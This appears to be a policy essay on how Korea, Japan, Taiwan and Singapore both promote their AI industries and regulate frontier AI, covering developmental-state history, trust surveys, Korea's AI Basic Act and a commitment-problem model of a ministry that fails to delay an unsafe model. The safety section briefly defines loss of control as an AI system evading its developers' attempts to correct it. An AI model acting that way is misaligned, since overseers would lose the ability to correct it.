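# How Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore Regulate Frontier AI While Promoting Their Own AI Industries

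## What a developmental state is, and how these four governments came to AI

In a developmental state, the bureaucracy uses finance, protection and targets to steer investment towards chosen industries, so that the country can catch up with richer ones. Japan is the original case. South Korea (hereafter Korea), Taiwan and, in its own way, Singapore did something similar, and all four grew rich within a couple of generations. *Political Institutions and Economic Performance* (Johnson, 1987) puts Korean income per head slightly below Nigeria's in 1950 and at more than twice Nigeria's in 1980. The same governments now promote artificial intelligence (AI) and write the safety rules for the most capable AI systems. Whether one state can do both jobs depends partly on how the older system worked, because much of it is still in place.

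### The bargain between state and firm

The American political scientist Chalmers Johnson gave the developmental state its name. *MITI and the Japanese Miracle* (Johnson, 1982) argued that Japan's growth can't be explained without the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran industrial policy from 1949 until 2001, when a reorganisation turned it into today's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). Every state intervenes in its economy, so Johnson distinguished states by the purpose of their intervention. In a regulatory state, and his example is the United States, officials look after the rules of competition. They may object that a firm is too big, but they have no view on which industries the country ought to have. Choosing those industries is the main job of officials in a developmental state.

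This required unusually able and powerful officials. Japan's economic ministries hired the best graduates of the best universities, drafted nearly all legislation and controlled the budget, and courts rarely constrained them. The ministries had little patience with American-style antitrust law. Johnson repeats Robert Ozaki's remark that MITI sometimes assumed private monopoly would do no harm provided the monopolists were Japanese. This may hint at how such a ministry would treat a safety rule, but it is only a hint, because MITI could accept high prices at home and might not have accepted a dangerous product.

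The steering is easiest to follow in Korea, where the economist Alice Amsden studied more than thirty large firms. It began with cheap credit. Park Chung Hee, who ruled from 1961 to 1979, nationalised the banks as one of his government's first acts, which let officials charge borrowers different interest rates (Amsden 1989, *Asia's Next Giant*). *East Asia's Challenge* (1990), Amsden's summary of her argument in *The American Prospect*, gives the rates after inflation. Loans on the informal "curb" market cost 15 to 20 percent, while important borrowers at the commercial banks paid about a quarter of that. Foreign loans, which the government kept for favoured firms in targeted industries, had negative rates, so those firms were in effect paid to invest.

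Officials also protected domestic industries from foreign competition. For 25 years, Koreans saw no foreign cars on their roads. Officials decided which firms could enter an industry, and they usually let in at least two but not many more, so that each could grow to an efficient size.

In return, the firms had to perform, above all by exporting. Amsden calls export targets the sternest discipline the government imposed, and even the best-connected large firms could not escape them. Firms that did well got licences to expand into new and more lucrative industries, while those that did badly could lose everything. Shinjin had a larger share of the Korean car market than Hyundai in the 1960s, but it went bankrupt in the 1970s and the government, acting as its banker, handed its factories to Daewoo. Amsden calls this arrangement reciprocity and contrasts it with Turkey and India, where governments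 gave out much the same subsidies but asked for little in return.

The firms that survived, including Hyundai and Samsung, are classic national champions, domestic firms that the state backs to compete abroad or secure supply at home. Most were also friends of the government, which weakens the story. Amsden concedes that officials had probably bailed out most of these friends at least once, and that politics decided who took over a bankrupt rival. The country's largest cement maker went to a group whose owner was an elder of the ruling party. She responds that the friends ran good factories, judging by measures such as reject rates and wasted material. These are a better test than profits, which a subsidy can inflate. But the factories an economist can visit are mostly those of firms that survived, so her evidence is less useful for judging how often poor performers kept their loans.

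Free-market economists tell the history differently, and Taiwan is one of their best cases. They argue that it took off because reforms between 1958 and 1962 let exporters buy and sell at close to world prices. Protection figures give this account some support. Effective protection, which measures how far tariffs and quotas raise the value that local manufacturers add above its world price, was 14 percent in Taiwan in 1969 and 112 percent in Argentina. *Governing the Market* (Wade, 1990) sets out the free-market account at length before disputing it. Robert Wade, a political economist, has some doubts about the method behind the protection figures but accepts that the free-market conditions were broadly present. He thinks they were far from enough to explain Taiwan's growth, and argues that the government led the market by pushing investment into industries that private firms would have entered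 later or not at all.

Credit gives a concrete example of the disagreement. In 1981 a secured bank loan in Taiwan carried interest of about 15 percent, and an informal loan 35 percent. Wade acknowledges that part of the gap reflects riskier borrowers and the collateral that banks demanded. But at 15 percent, more people wanted loans than the banks could serve, so someone had to choose who got them. The American Prospect essay points out that Taiwan, like Korea, had nationalised its banks.

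When a state works this closely with business, its officials may end up working for the firms. In *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), the sociologist Peter Evans compares the computer industries of Korea, Brazil and India in the 1970s and 1980s to explain why this happened more in some countries than in others. His answer is that officials need to be both autonomous and embedded in industry, a combination Korea came close to having. Officials have autonomy when selection on merit and long careers tie them to their ministry instead of to patrons. They are embedded when they bargain constantly with the firms they steer. A ministry needs these ties to know what industry can do, but it also needs autonomy to look beyond the interests of individual firms.

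Evans also separates the roles a state can play. A "custodian" mostly polices firms, while a "midwife" uses tariffs, subsidies and encouragement to help new ones form. Korea acted as a midwife and built the strongest industry of the three, while Brazil and India used up scarce staff on restrictive rules and state-owned computer makers. This is weak evidence against regulating AI, though industry ministries may be tempted to use it that way. Evans scored countries on how strong their computer firms became, so his comparison could show policing holding firms back but not any harm it prevented. Preventing harm matters more for AI because it might help someone make a pathogen, which was not a worry about personal computers in 1985.

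### Singapore's version

Amsden excludes Singapore from her model, arguing that a city-state had no farming or raw-material economy to transform. Singapore also did not build its growth on private conglomerates like Korea's chaebol. Its government worked through statutory boards, which *Statutory boards* (Quah 2010), following an earlier author, describes as autonomous agencies backed by special legislation and given specific functions. The best known is the Economic Development Board. According to the Country Studies handbook on Singapore, it started in 1961 to promote investment, run industrial estates and lend to industry, and a new development bank took over the lending in 1968.

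Much of the investment Singapore's government sought was foreign. It offered multinationals a good place to operate and filled gaps with companies of its own, many of them under the state holding company Temasek. Country Studies notes that the government readily closed unprofitable state companies, so these firms faced something like the discipline Amsden describes. The government could not discipline multinationals in the same way, because they could move their factories to another country.

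The Civil Service College's *Staying Ahead of the Game*, an opinion piece from the government's training school, maintains that Singapore doesn't favour companies by nationality and that the difference between foreign and local companies no longer matters. Singapore's government has good reason to say this because the country depends on foreign investment, and Temasek's existence complicates the claim. Still, the piece seems right about the main contrast with Korea, which is that a Singaporean regulator has fewer national champions to protect and more reason to worry about what a foreign laboratory will think of a new rule.

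### Whether the label still fits

Most of this literature describes countries that were still catching up, under governments that did not expect to lose power. Japan, Korea and Taiwan are now rich democracies, and their big firms raise money and sell worldwide. Johnson thought the governments' authoritarian streak was connected to development, because investors plan further ahead when they know who will be in charge. Amsden was less sure, and took Japan as a sign that discipline and democracy can go together.

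Evans had a different worry, that a developmental state would undermine itself by succeeding, because the strong firms it builds no longer need it. In 1992 Chung Ju Yung, the founder of Hyundai, ran for president of Korea on the slogan "Get government out of business". Evans also found officials inside the elite Economic Planning Board, often American-trained economists, who wanted the state to do less. Wong (2004), in *The Adaptive Developmental State in East Asia*, adds trade rules and the 1997 Asian financial crisis to these pressures, but sees the model as adapting to them. The title of Carroll and Jarvis's chapter, *Disembedding Autonomy*, reverses Evans's phrase "embedded autonomy", and the chapter opens a book about Asia "after" the developmental state.

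Korea's AI policy is a good test of who is right. In June 2025 the government announced a contest to build a national AI model. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) describe how it works in *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Fifteen consortia entered and the government picked five. It gives them computing power, data and money to recruit researchers, judges them roughly every six months, drops the losers and moves their resources to the survivors. This matches Amsden's description of reciprocity almost exactly, including the reuse of the losers' assets.

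The contest money, however, gives the government little leverage over the largest companies. The contest's whole budget is about $350 million. In July 2026 Korea announced a data-centre programme worth $919 billion, and SK Group, GS Group and Naver are to build its first phase. Under Park the chaebol borrowed from the state, but for the first round of the contest the government had to rent computing from two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver, to supply the other three. Losing contest money would do little more than embarrass a group of that size. It is more serious for a startup like Motif Technologies, which has fewer than thirty people and which the government dropped in August 2026. Kan and colleagues think Motif may now have to leave Korea to find capital and computing.

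The term "developmental state" still fits these governments' methods, but it fits their power over their largest firms much less well. A safety regulator would have to rely on that power.

### From ships and steel to frontier AI

Japan was the first of the four to pursue AI. In the early 1980s MITI launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence, which Johnson cited at the time as an unambiguous example of industrial targeting. The project ended a decade later without commercial success. MITI's successor, METI, is now trying again with subsidies for AI developers and for Rapidus, a new maker of advanced chips. Taiwan came to AI through hardware. The chipmaker TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI processors, grew out of a state laboratory in 1987 with the government as its largest founding investor. Singapore has followed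 its usual approach of attracting foreign firms and adding public research programmes around them.

A newer motive is fear of losing access to American models. In 2026 the US government temporarily banned Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and releases from its rival OpenAI also ran late. Kan and colleagues take this as proof that everyone else's access depends on two companies and the US government. Korea's chosen remedy is sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a country can train, change and run without depending on a foreign supplier. All four are middle powers in the sense that they have real economic or diplomatic weight but are neither the United States nor China.

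Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model can stop qualifying within a year without changing. Few if any models from these four countries have qualified. Motif's latest model, which cost only about $15 million in computing, was the best openly downloadable model from outside China when Kan and colleagues wrote in September 2026, but the leading closed models in the United States were further ahead. A frontier safety rule in Seoul or Tokyo therefore mostly affects foreign companies today, though it would also affect domestic ones if the industrial policy worked.

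Safety rules for such models address misuse, loss of control and large accidents. Misuse is possible because a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, and one with extensive information about biology might help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developers did not intend and gets around their attempts to correct it. Large accidents can happen without any bad intent, as when a faulty system brings down a power grid or a payment network.

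In each case, much of the harm would fall on people who neither built nor bought the model, while the developer bears the drawbacks of the safeguards every day. Kan and colleagues complain that protections against cyber and biological misuse often stop honest users from doing harmless work. If they're right, a firm that leaves out these protections offers most of its customers a slightly better product, and a ministry that wants the firm to catch up will notice that too.

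### Who promotes and who regulates

The table shows who does what. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and develops methods for testing them. It usually has no power to impose penalties.

| | Main AI or chip firms | Lead promoting body | Lead regulating body | Governing law | Safety institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage; Samsung, SK Hynix (chips) | Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) | MSIT | Korean AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Safety Institute (2024), inside the state laboratory ETRI |
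| Japan | SoftBank, NTT, Preferred Networks; Rapidus (chips) | METI | Cabinet Office, under the AI Strategic Headquarters | AI Promotion Act (2025) | AI Safety Institute (2024), inside a public IT agency |
| Taiwan | TSMC, MediaTek, Foxconn | Ministry of Digital Affairs; National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) | NSTC, with sector ministries | Taiwanese AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | None under that name; AI Evaluation Center (2023) |
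| Singapore | Few local champions; plants of Micron and GlobalFoundries (chips) | Economic Development Board; Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | IMDA, with sector regulators | No general AI law | AI Safety Institute (2024), at Nanyang Technological University |

MSIT in Korea, IMDA in Singapore and the NSTC in Taiwan each promote AI and regulate it. Japan puts a cabinet body in charge, though its AI law is mostly about promotion. It is unclear whether a body that is meant to help AI firms succeed can also restrain them.

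Korea's history offers some encouragement that a developmental state can enforce AI safety rules. Park's officials mostly punished failing firms, whereas a safety order has to restrain a successful one, perhaps the week before a launch. But the Korean government restrained successful firms too. At the end of 1986 it controlled the prices of as many as 110 products, from steel to nylon stockings, to curb monopoly power. A law from the 1960s threatened anyone who illegally moved $1 million or more out of the country with at least ten years in prison and at most the death penalty. Amsden thinks businessmen believed the threat for two decades. However, keeping capital in the country served the government's growth plan, which delaying a national champion's best AI model would not do.

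AI safety is also harder to measure than export performance. Amsden liked export targets because they were unambiguous. Officials could check how many cars a company sold abroad without taking its word for it. Sales don't show how close a model came to helping someone with a pathogen, so somebody has to test for that. A ministry that has staked money and its reputation on the model then has to act on the results.

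## The view that promotion and safety support each other

Korea, Japan and Singapore have each explained why a ministry that wants its AI industry to grow would also want to keep it safe. They argue that safety rules enlarge the market, because people and firms use AI more when they trust it, and that tested products sell better abroad. They also argue that a state that pays for computing and data can demand safety in return, and that officials who work closely with firms understand the technology better than outsiders would.

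### How the governments put it

The title of Korea's AI law pairs development with trust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates it as the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The law's stated purpose is to protect rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness, both through "sound development" and trust. In the English contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026), the title of the chapter that covers the AI Safety Institute includes the phrase "foundation for trust".

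Two days before the law took effect, Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister for AI policy at MSIT, said the goal was for people to use AI "with a sense of trust", not to stop development (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The ministry also openly described growth in the domestic industry as the law's main purpose.

In a one-page outline of the AI Promotion Act, Japan's Cabinet Office gives two reasons for the law, that Japan lags in AI and that many citizens are worried about it. The law's purpose clause gives more weight to promotion. In Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), Article 1 is about promotion, better lives and the economy. Risk comes up in Article 3, which requires transparency because of the danger of crime, data leaks and copyright infringement.

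More recently, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) set the goal of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world" while ensuring safety. The Cabinet Office treats "Trustworthy AI" as Japan's competitive edge and hopes to extend the country's reputation for reliability in other fields to AI.

Singapore's government presents the country as a trusted place to build and use AI, a pitch that suits foreign investors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) introduces voluntary guidance for AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf. It describes an approach that combines guardrails with "space for innovation" and aims for a global ecosystem in which people can trust AI.

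### Whether distrust keeps people from using AI

The adoption claim holds only if distrust keeps people from using AI and safety rules reduce that distrust. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on both points. It reports a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. The countries include Korea, Japan and Singapore but not Taiwan.

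The survey results appear to support the ministries' view, but they do not show that confidence in institutions causes trust in AI. This confidence, meaning a belief that current laws make AI safe and that companies and governments will use it in the public interest, was the strongest predictor of trust in the survey's statistical model. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it scored 0.62 standard deviations higher on trust, other things equal. The figure was 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for worries about risk. But each person answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who is optimistic about AI in general will probably give favourable answers about both the laws and the technology. Gillespie and colleagues warn against inferring causes from these figures.

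Changes over time are more informative. In the 17 countries that the team had also surveyed in 2022, the share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent while their trust in it fell slightly, so distrust does not entirely prevent use. But use grew most where trust held up, with a correlation of about 0.7 across countries between the change in trust in AI at work and the change in its use. In Japan, the share of employees who trusted AI at work fell from 43 to 27 percent, and the share using it rose only from 49 to 51 percent. The sample is small, using AI can also build trust, and use in India and China was already too high to grow much, but this is still decent evidence that trust affects use.

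The link from rules to trust looks much weaker. Changes in how adequate people thought the laws were have almost no correlation with changes in use. Koreans' rating of their laws rose from 3.4 to 4.0 out of 7, the largest rise of any country, but their trust in AI at work fell slightly. Japanese respondents also rated their laws slightly higher, even as Japan had one of the steepest falls in trust. One reason may be that most people in the survey did not know of any law or policy that applied to AI, so the laws could do little to reassure them.

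Non-users have mostly given reasons other than distrust. Among employees who never used AI at work, 58 percent told Gillespie and colleagues that it wasn't useful or necessary for their job. Only 12 percent mentioned distrust, the same share that mentioned access or cost. Another 14 percent said AI tools were not approved or allowed, and some of those bans presumably reflect an employer's distrust.

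National surveys give the adoption claim mixed support. The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Paid Subscriptions Increase Sevenfold Year-on-Year, Usage Becomes More Diverse* offers some support, reporting that 58.9 percent of Korean non-users feared leaks of personal information, nearly as many as the 65.2 percent who thought AI would be too difficult. Japanese non-users mostly didn't know how to use AI or saw no need for it, and mentioned security less often, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2024). Many Japanese firms worry about accuracy, according to a survey of 10,312 businesses reported by Kyodo News (2026), but this concern is as much about quality as about trust.

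Meanwhile, use has grown quickly without much help from safety rules. Japan's AI law has no penalties, and MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026) reports that the share of individuals there who use generative AI rose from 26.7 to 58.8 percent between two successive government white papers. In Korea, Son reports that the share of people who had tried generative AI rose from 12.3 percent in 2023 to 38.9 percent in 2025, before the Korean AI Basic Act took effect. In a separate Korean survey covered by the news site DigitalToday, 62 percent used generative AI and only 44 percent agreed that its outputs were reliable.

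In that survey, ChatGPT was the most used service, at 90.6 percent. If a Korean safety rule persuades more people there to try AI, much of the new business will go to OpenAI, at least until domestic models can compete for it. This might not matter to Singapore, but Korea is trying to build its own industry.

### Trust in products and control of catastrophic risk

The adoption claim has a larger problem, which is that trust in everyday products differs from control of catastrophic risk. People distrust chatbots that invent facts or leak personal data. They can notice these faults and switch to another product, so a firm that fixes them may gain customers. Customers can't easily notice that a model would help a stranger make a pathogen, and might not like the product any less for it. The claim is therefore a reasonable argument for rules on accuracy, privacy and labelling, but a poor one for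 safety duties on frontier models. Jie reports that when the Korean law took effect, officials believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria for its frontier duties. Any trust the law built in its first weeks must have come from its other parts.

The governments' best reply would be that if one company's model caused a disaster, people might turn against every company's AI. The company would bear only part of that loss, while a ministry responsible for the whole industry would bear nearly all of it, so the ministry should care more about preventing the disaster than any single firm does. This seems right, but it requires officials to give proper weight to something that has never happened, when they can see the harm from a delayed launch immediately.

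### Attaching conditions to public money

Conditional subsidies avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on what customers notice. Suppose a ministry gives a developer computing power in instalments. It could require the developer to let a safety institute test each model for cyber and biological misuse before release, and hold back the next instalment until the developer fixed any problems the testers found. An outside regulator usually has to wait until a firm breaks a rule, prove it, and then impose a penalty that legislators fixed in advance. A funder can instead write conditions into the contract, including ones that go beyond what the law requires.

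The state also has more financial leverage as a funder than as a regulator. The Korean AI Basic Act caps fines at 30 million won, or about $20,300. An even split of the $350 million budget for Korea's model contest would give each of the five original teams $70 million, more than three thousand times the maximum fine. The state would in effect be applying the old reciprocity, with safety tests added to the performance targets.

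So far the laws contain few safety conditions on government support, though they leave room for them. Article 12 of Japan's AI Promotion Act requires the government to make computing facilities and datasets widely available to researchers and businesses, and it attaches no safety condition. But Article 7 obliges businesses to cooperate with the government's measures, which might give officials a basis for asking them to meet such conditions.

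Korea has gone further by using public purchasing to encourage caution. Under Article 35, state agencies give priority to high-impact AI (the kind used in sensitive fields such as health care or hiring) if its supplier has assessed the effects on fundamental rights. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes this as a relatively novel use of procurement. The assessment is otherwise voluntary, so the preference gives suppliers a financial reason to do it, and it could influence foreign suppliers that never apply for a subsidy. But it rewards work on rights, which may not include testing for catastrophic misuse.

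A newer rule may also weaken suppliers' incentive to do an assessment, since they have less to gain from one if almost any AI product gets preference. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Amendment to AI Framework Act Enforcement Decree Prepared*, agencies were to give priority to AI products in general from July 2026. A product qualifies if an industry association confirms that it uses AI or if MSIT lists it. Officials who buy a product that causes losses are not liable unless they acted with intent or gross negligence.

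The clearest evidence that subsidies give governments leverage over safety would be a case where a ministry refused or withdrew a subsidy on safety grounds when it would otherwise have funded the project. Dropping a weak performer wouldn't count, nor would a safety clause that has never been invoked. Korea's contest is the obvious place to look. Finding no such case would not quite prove that subsidies fail to influence safety, because a firm afraid of losing its subsidized computing might fix the problem quietly. But that should leave some trace, such as a bad test result followed by a delayed release.

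Even if public funding gave governments influence over AI developers, that influence would be limited. Neither American developers nor the largest Korean groups need money from Seoul or Tokyo. Startups do, but few of them are training anything very dangerous yet. If the policy succeeds and one of them reaches the frontier, private investors will presumably be eager to fund it, and the ministry could lose its influence over the firm at about the time it most needs it.

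### What officials learn from firms

Officials need to know what to ask for in order to set good conditions. MSIT drafted the decree that implements the Korean law after more than 70 rounds of consultation with industry, academics, civil society and other ministries, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. Singapore's IMDA likewise used comments from companies and government agencies in its guidance on AI agents. The guidance recommends limits on the tools and data an agent can reach, and checkpoints where a human has to approve its actions. Officials who had never talked to a firm that uses agents could easily restrict the wrong tools or data.

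Firms are less helpful on catastrophic misuse. Few companies in these countries have built a frontier model, so most have little experience to share, and a company that had built one might prefer to play down what it found. Officials learn about dangerous capabilities mainly by having skilled people test the models. Japan's ministries have worked closely with industry for decades, and the country has had an AI safety institute since 2024. Yet in its July 2026 plan, the Cabinet Office still wants to "fundamentally strengthen" the institute, recruit more technical staff, and create new ways to feed test results into ministries' rules and guidelines.

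Closeness to industry has evidently not provided this expertise by itself. A regulator can also consult an industry without promoting it. An independent agency could hold 70 meetings too, though firms might be less frank if it had nothing to offer them.

### Selling tested products abroad

Japan's government emphasizes the export claim most. Its plan combines public platforms for testing AI, work on international standards and help for companies selling to developing countries. The Korean law similarly supports both overseas expansion, in Article 22, and safety certification, in Article 30.

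The claim is most plausible where foreign governments demand proof of safety. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to treat AI governance as part of entering the Korean market, and to prepare labels, risk plans and records before launch. Korean exporters face similar demands in the European Union, and firms that already keep such records at home should find those demands easier to meet. How much these firms save depends on whether foreign authorities accept tests done in Korea or Japan. Agreement on standards may therefore help exporters more than stricter tests at home.

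In a survey covered in The Asia Business Daily's *ChatGPT Tops Generative AI Usage Among Koreans*, Korean companies named marketing and distribution, poor information about local laws, and trouble finding support staff as the major obstacles abroad. Missing certificates don't seem to be their main problem. The complaint about local laws gives the export claim a little support, although legal advice would help a firm that doesn't know another country's rules more than a safety test would. The survey may also miss sales lost because a buyer had doubts, since companies may never learn about them. Stronger evidence would be foreign customers choosing a tested Korean or Japanese model over an untested rival that was cheaper or more capable.

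## The view that a ministry will not restrain the firms it promotes

This dispute is sharpest in Korea, because MSIT both funds the national AI programme and enforces the Korean AI Basic Act. Critics, including civil society groups, the state's human rights commission and a privacy lawyer, expect the ministry to favour growth over safety whenever the two conflict. Most of them worry about hiring software and hospital tools, and say much less about models that could help someone make a pathogen. Their argument applies to both kinds of system, but most of their evidence is about everyday uses.

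### What Korean civil society objects to

Chang Yeo-kyeong runs the Institute for Digital Rights, which grew out of Korea's movement against state surveillance. In an interview in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 1. Who Does Technology Control?)* (2026), she compares current AI policy to a more polished version of the growth model of the 1970s and 1980s. Her main complaint is that MSIT runs the National AI Strategy Committee almost alone, and that consulting the health or environment ministries is often a formality.

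Chang told Seong-Yi Kim (2026), in *The Rights of the "Affected Person"*, that lawmakers introduced 19 nearly identical AI bills, which parliament merged and passed in December 2024 during a fight over impeaching the president. Chang sees this as a lobbying technique, with the near-copies serving as backups. That's possible, but lawmakers also copy each other's bills to claim credit for a popular cause. Civil society groups also kept out a clause that would have allowed products first and regulated them later, and they got impact assessments and the term "affected person" into the law. An industry with full control of the process probably wouldn't have conceded these.

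Chang uses a hospital patient as an example of an "affected person". A global company builds a general model, the Korean telecoms firm KT adapts it, and a hospital uses it to help decide who gets surgery. MSIT's draft rules impose legal duties on KT but not on the hospital, so a patient whom the system misdiagnoses can't demand an explanation from the hospital.

Chang worries about job seekers whom AI systems reject, but MSIT seems to be concerned with people who can't afford AI. The law defines "AI-vulnerable" people as those who have difficulty using AI products. In May 2026 the ministry proposed adding job seekers and farmers, among others, because they have less access to expensive AI services, according to Shin & Kim's note on the draft decree amendment to strengthen the AI industry (2026).

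The National Human Rights Commission shares many of her concerns. MLex's *South Korea rights commission supports regulatory provisions in AI law* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the commission asked parliament to be cautious about a bill to suspend some of the law's duties on companies. The *Korea CSO Joint Statement* (2025), by the Institute for Digital Rights and more than a dozen other groups, lists eight objections the commission raised that December to MSIT's draft decree. The commission wanted protection for affected persons, and a lower computing threshold for frontier duties because no Korean model reached the proposed one. It also wanted MSIT to delete those exceptions to government investigations that had no basis in the law.

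The objection about investigations is the sceptics' strongest evidence, because agencies rarely volunteer to investigate less, although MSIT may only have wanted to spare firms from frivolous complaints. The groups' own evidence of bias is weaker. They infer that a briefing MSIT held two days after the comment period closed was for industry, but concede that outsiders do not know what was discussed.

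### Weak on purpose

Kyoungsic Min makes a legal argument for this view in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, criticizing the small fines, grace period and high threshold for frontier models in the draft decree of September 2025. MSIT could have added new uses to the list of high-risk AI but chose not to. The government also renamed the law's central body from the National AI Committee to the National AI Strategy Committee, which Min reads as a shift from oversight to growth.

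Chambers and Partners reported that MSIT itself presented the draft as putting promotion first, so "by design" is a fair description. The two sides largely agree about what MSIT intended in 2025, but they disagree about whether it would act differently if a Korean firm were about to release a dangerous model.

### Capture

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it is meant to supervise. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain the regulation they want, because each firm has a lot at stake while each member of the public has very little. The firms therefore pay for lobbyists and follow every draft of the rules, while most voters never hear of them. In one test, he found that American states in the 1930s set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers relied more on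 trucks and where railways faced less competition from them.

Frontier AI fits this pattern because the cost of safeguards falls on a few firms while the risk is spread across the public. Korean industry got much of what it wanted. Asia Economy's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* reports that industry called for a grace period of two to three years at a parliamentary hearing in February 2025. MSIT announced one that September. Some of the officials in charge of AI also came from firms in the national model contest.

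But a ministry that sincerely believed in catching up would have granted the grace period without any lobbying. Industry also kept complaining. *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that companies said the rules would hurt competitiveness, while civil society called them "virtually non-existent". Companies can easily complain even when a ministry favours them, so this doesn't refute capture. But the sceptics' argument doesn't depend on capture, because an honest ministry could also fail to restrain the firms it promotes.

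### Why an honest ministry might not keep its word

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants to keep people from building on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams there. But people know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway and the government pays for the dams. The government's announcement was sincere, but it was not a credible commitment, which is a promise or threat that others believe because breaking it would harm whoever made it.

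To apply this to AI, suppose a national champion is about to release a model that might help someone carry out a serious attack. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that delaying the release would do the ministry 10 units of harm through missed targets and embarrassment. Releasing the model would do 15 units of expected harm, but the ministry would bear only 5, because most of the harm would fall on people whose losses don't affect its budget or reputation. Since 5 is less than 10, the ministry allows the release.

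The firm can work this out in advance. Suppose that a year earlier it could have spent 3 on safety to cut the expected harm from 15 to 3, and that a delay would cost it 8. If it expected the ministry to delay an unsafe model, it would spend the 3 to avoid losing 8. Because it expects no delay, it saves the 3 and leaves everyone else facing 12 more in expected harm.

The ministry is worse off too, because it bears a third of the harm and the safety work would have cut its expected loss from 5 to 1. It therefore has good reason to threaten a delay, and may mean it. But when the launch comes, a delay would still lose the ministry 10 and spare it only 5, so appointing a more honest minister wouldn't help.

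The ministry would also not have to carry out a credible threat to delay a model, because the firm would do the safety work and remove the reason for the delay.

### What would change the result

Each change below is enough, on these numbers, to make the ministry's threat believable or to make the firm spend the 3 without it.

| Change | New comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent regulator with no promotion cost | Delay costs it 0; release costs it 5 | It delays an unsafe model |
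| Automatic penalty of 6 for skipping the safety work | Firm pays 3 for safety or 6 in penalties | Firm does the work |
| Courts make the firm pay half of any harm | Safety costs 3 and saves the firm 6 | Firm does the work |
| Treaty partners impose a cost of 6 for an unsafe release | Delay costs the ministry 10; release costs it 11 | Ministry delays |
| Public blame raises the ministry's share from 5 to 11 | Delay costs the ministry 10; release costs it 11 | Ministry delays |

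An independent regulator is the most popular remedy, but it can be too cautious. If it loses nothing from delay, it will want to delay even the safer model, which still carries some risk. The firm then gains nothing by spending the 3. Such a regulator needs a published standard, so that firms know they can launch if they meet it.

Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), shows that a regulator can be independent of MSIT and still share the government's enthusiasm for AI. In 2021 it fined the startup behind Iruda, a chatbot that had used the private messages of about 600,000 people, and Min thinks privacy law is now the only Korean law strong enough to deal with AI. But in August 2026, PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed* (2026) announced an amendment giving firms a legal basis to use personal data for AI development in the public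 interest.

Automatic penalties work only if investigations are automatic too, because a ministry that can't waive a fine may still decline to look for the violation. This is why the commission's objection to the investigation exceptions matters.

Courts can hold firms liable without involving the ministry. In the example, safety work pays for itself once the firm expects to pay for more than a quarter of the harm it causes, but Korean victims may struggle to recover that much. In Kim Dong-won's report on the confusion over high-impact AI (2026), a researcher at the National Assembly's research service complained that the AI law contains too little about compensation. Iruda's victims won damages only in August 2025, more than four years after the fine. A catastrophe could also cost far more than any startup owns, so even a perfect court could make the startup pay for only part of the harm.

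Treaty duties rely on other governments noticing the release and being willing to make Korea pay for it. They too have industries to protect.

On these numbers, public blame would make the ministry act only if it expected, before the launch, to bear more than two-thirds of the harm. A recent scandal over AI cheating in the university entrance exam suggests that the prospect of blame may not make officials act early. Few failures are easier for Korean parents to notice, yet Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an AI ethics association, says that officials had repeated warnings and met in July 2026 but announced measures only a week before the exam (Park Sang-hyuk's interview *Korea Regulates AI Less Than the US and China* (2026)). Still, education officials had no AI firm to protect, so the case looks more like ordinary slowness than a conflict of interest, and splitting up MSIT would not fix slowness.

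### How defenders of a single ministry can reply

If a model from Korea's national contest caused a serious accident, MSIT could hardly blame anyone else because it runs the programme, so its share of the harm might be well above 5. The ministry also shows some signs of caring about public opinion. In August 2026 it added accountability to its draft AI ethics principles after receiving 116 written comments, according to Choi Hyo-kyung's report on the revised principles (2026). But these principles are not binding, so the change placed very little burden on the firms the ministry promotes.

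Ownership can also discourage a ministry from looking for problems. A bad test result before launch leaves a record that officials knew of the risk, but without one they can call a disaster unforeseeable. The threat of blame is therefore more effective when another body runs the tests or the ministry has to publish the results. Japan's nuclear industry, which one ministry both promoted and policed, is a reason to take this concern seriously.

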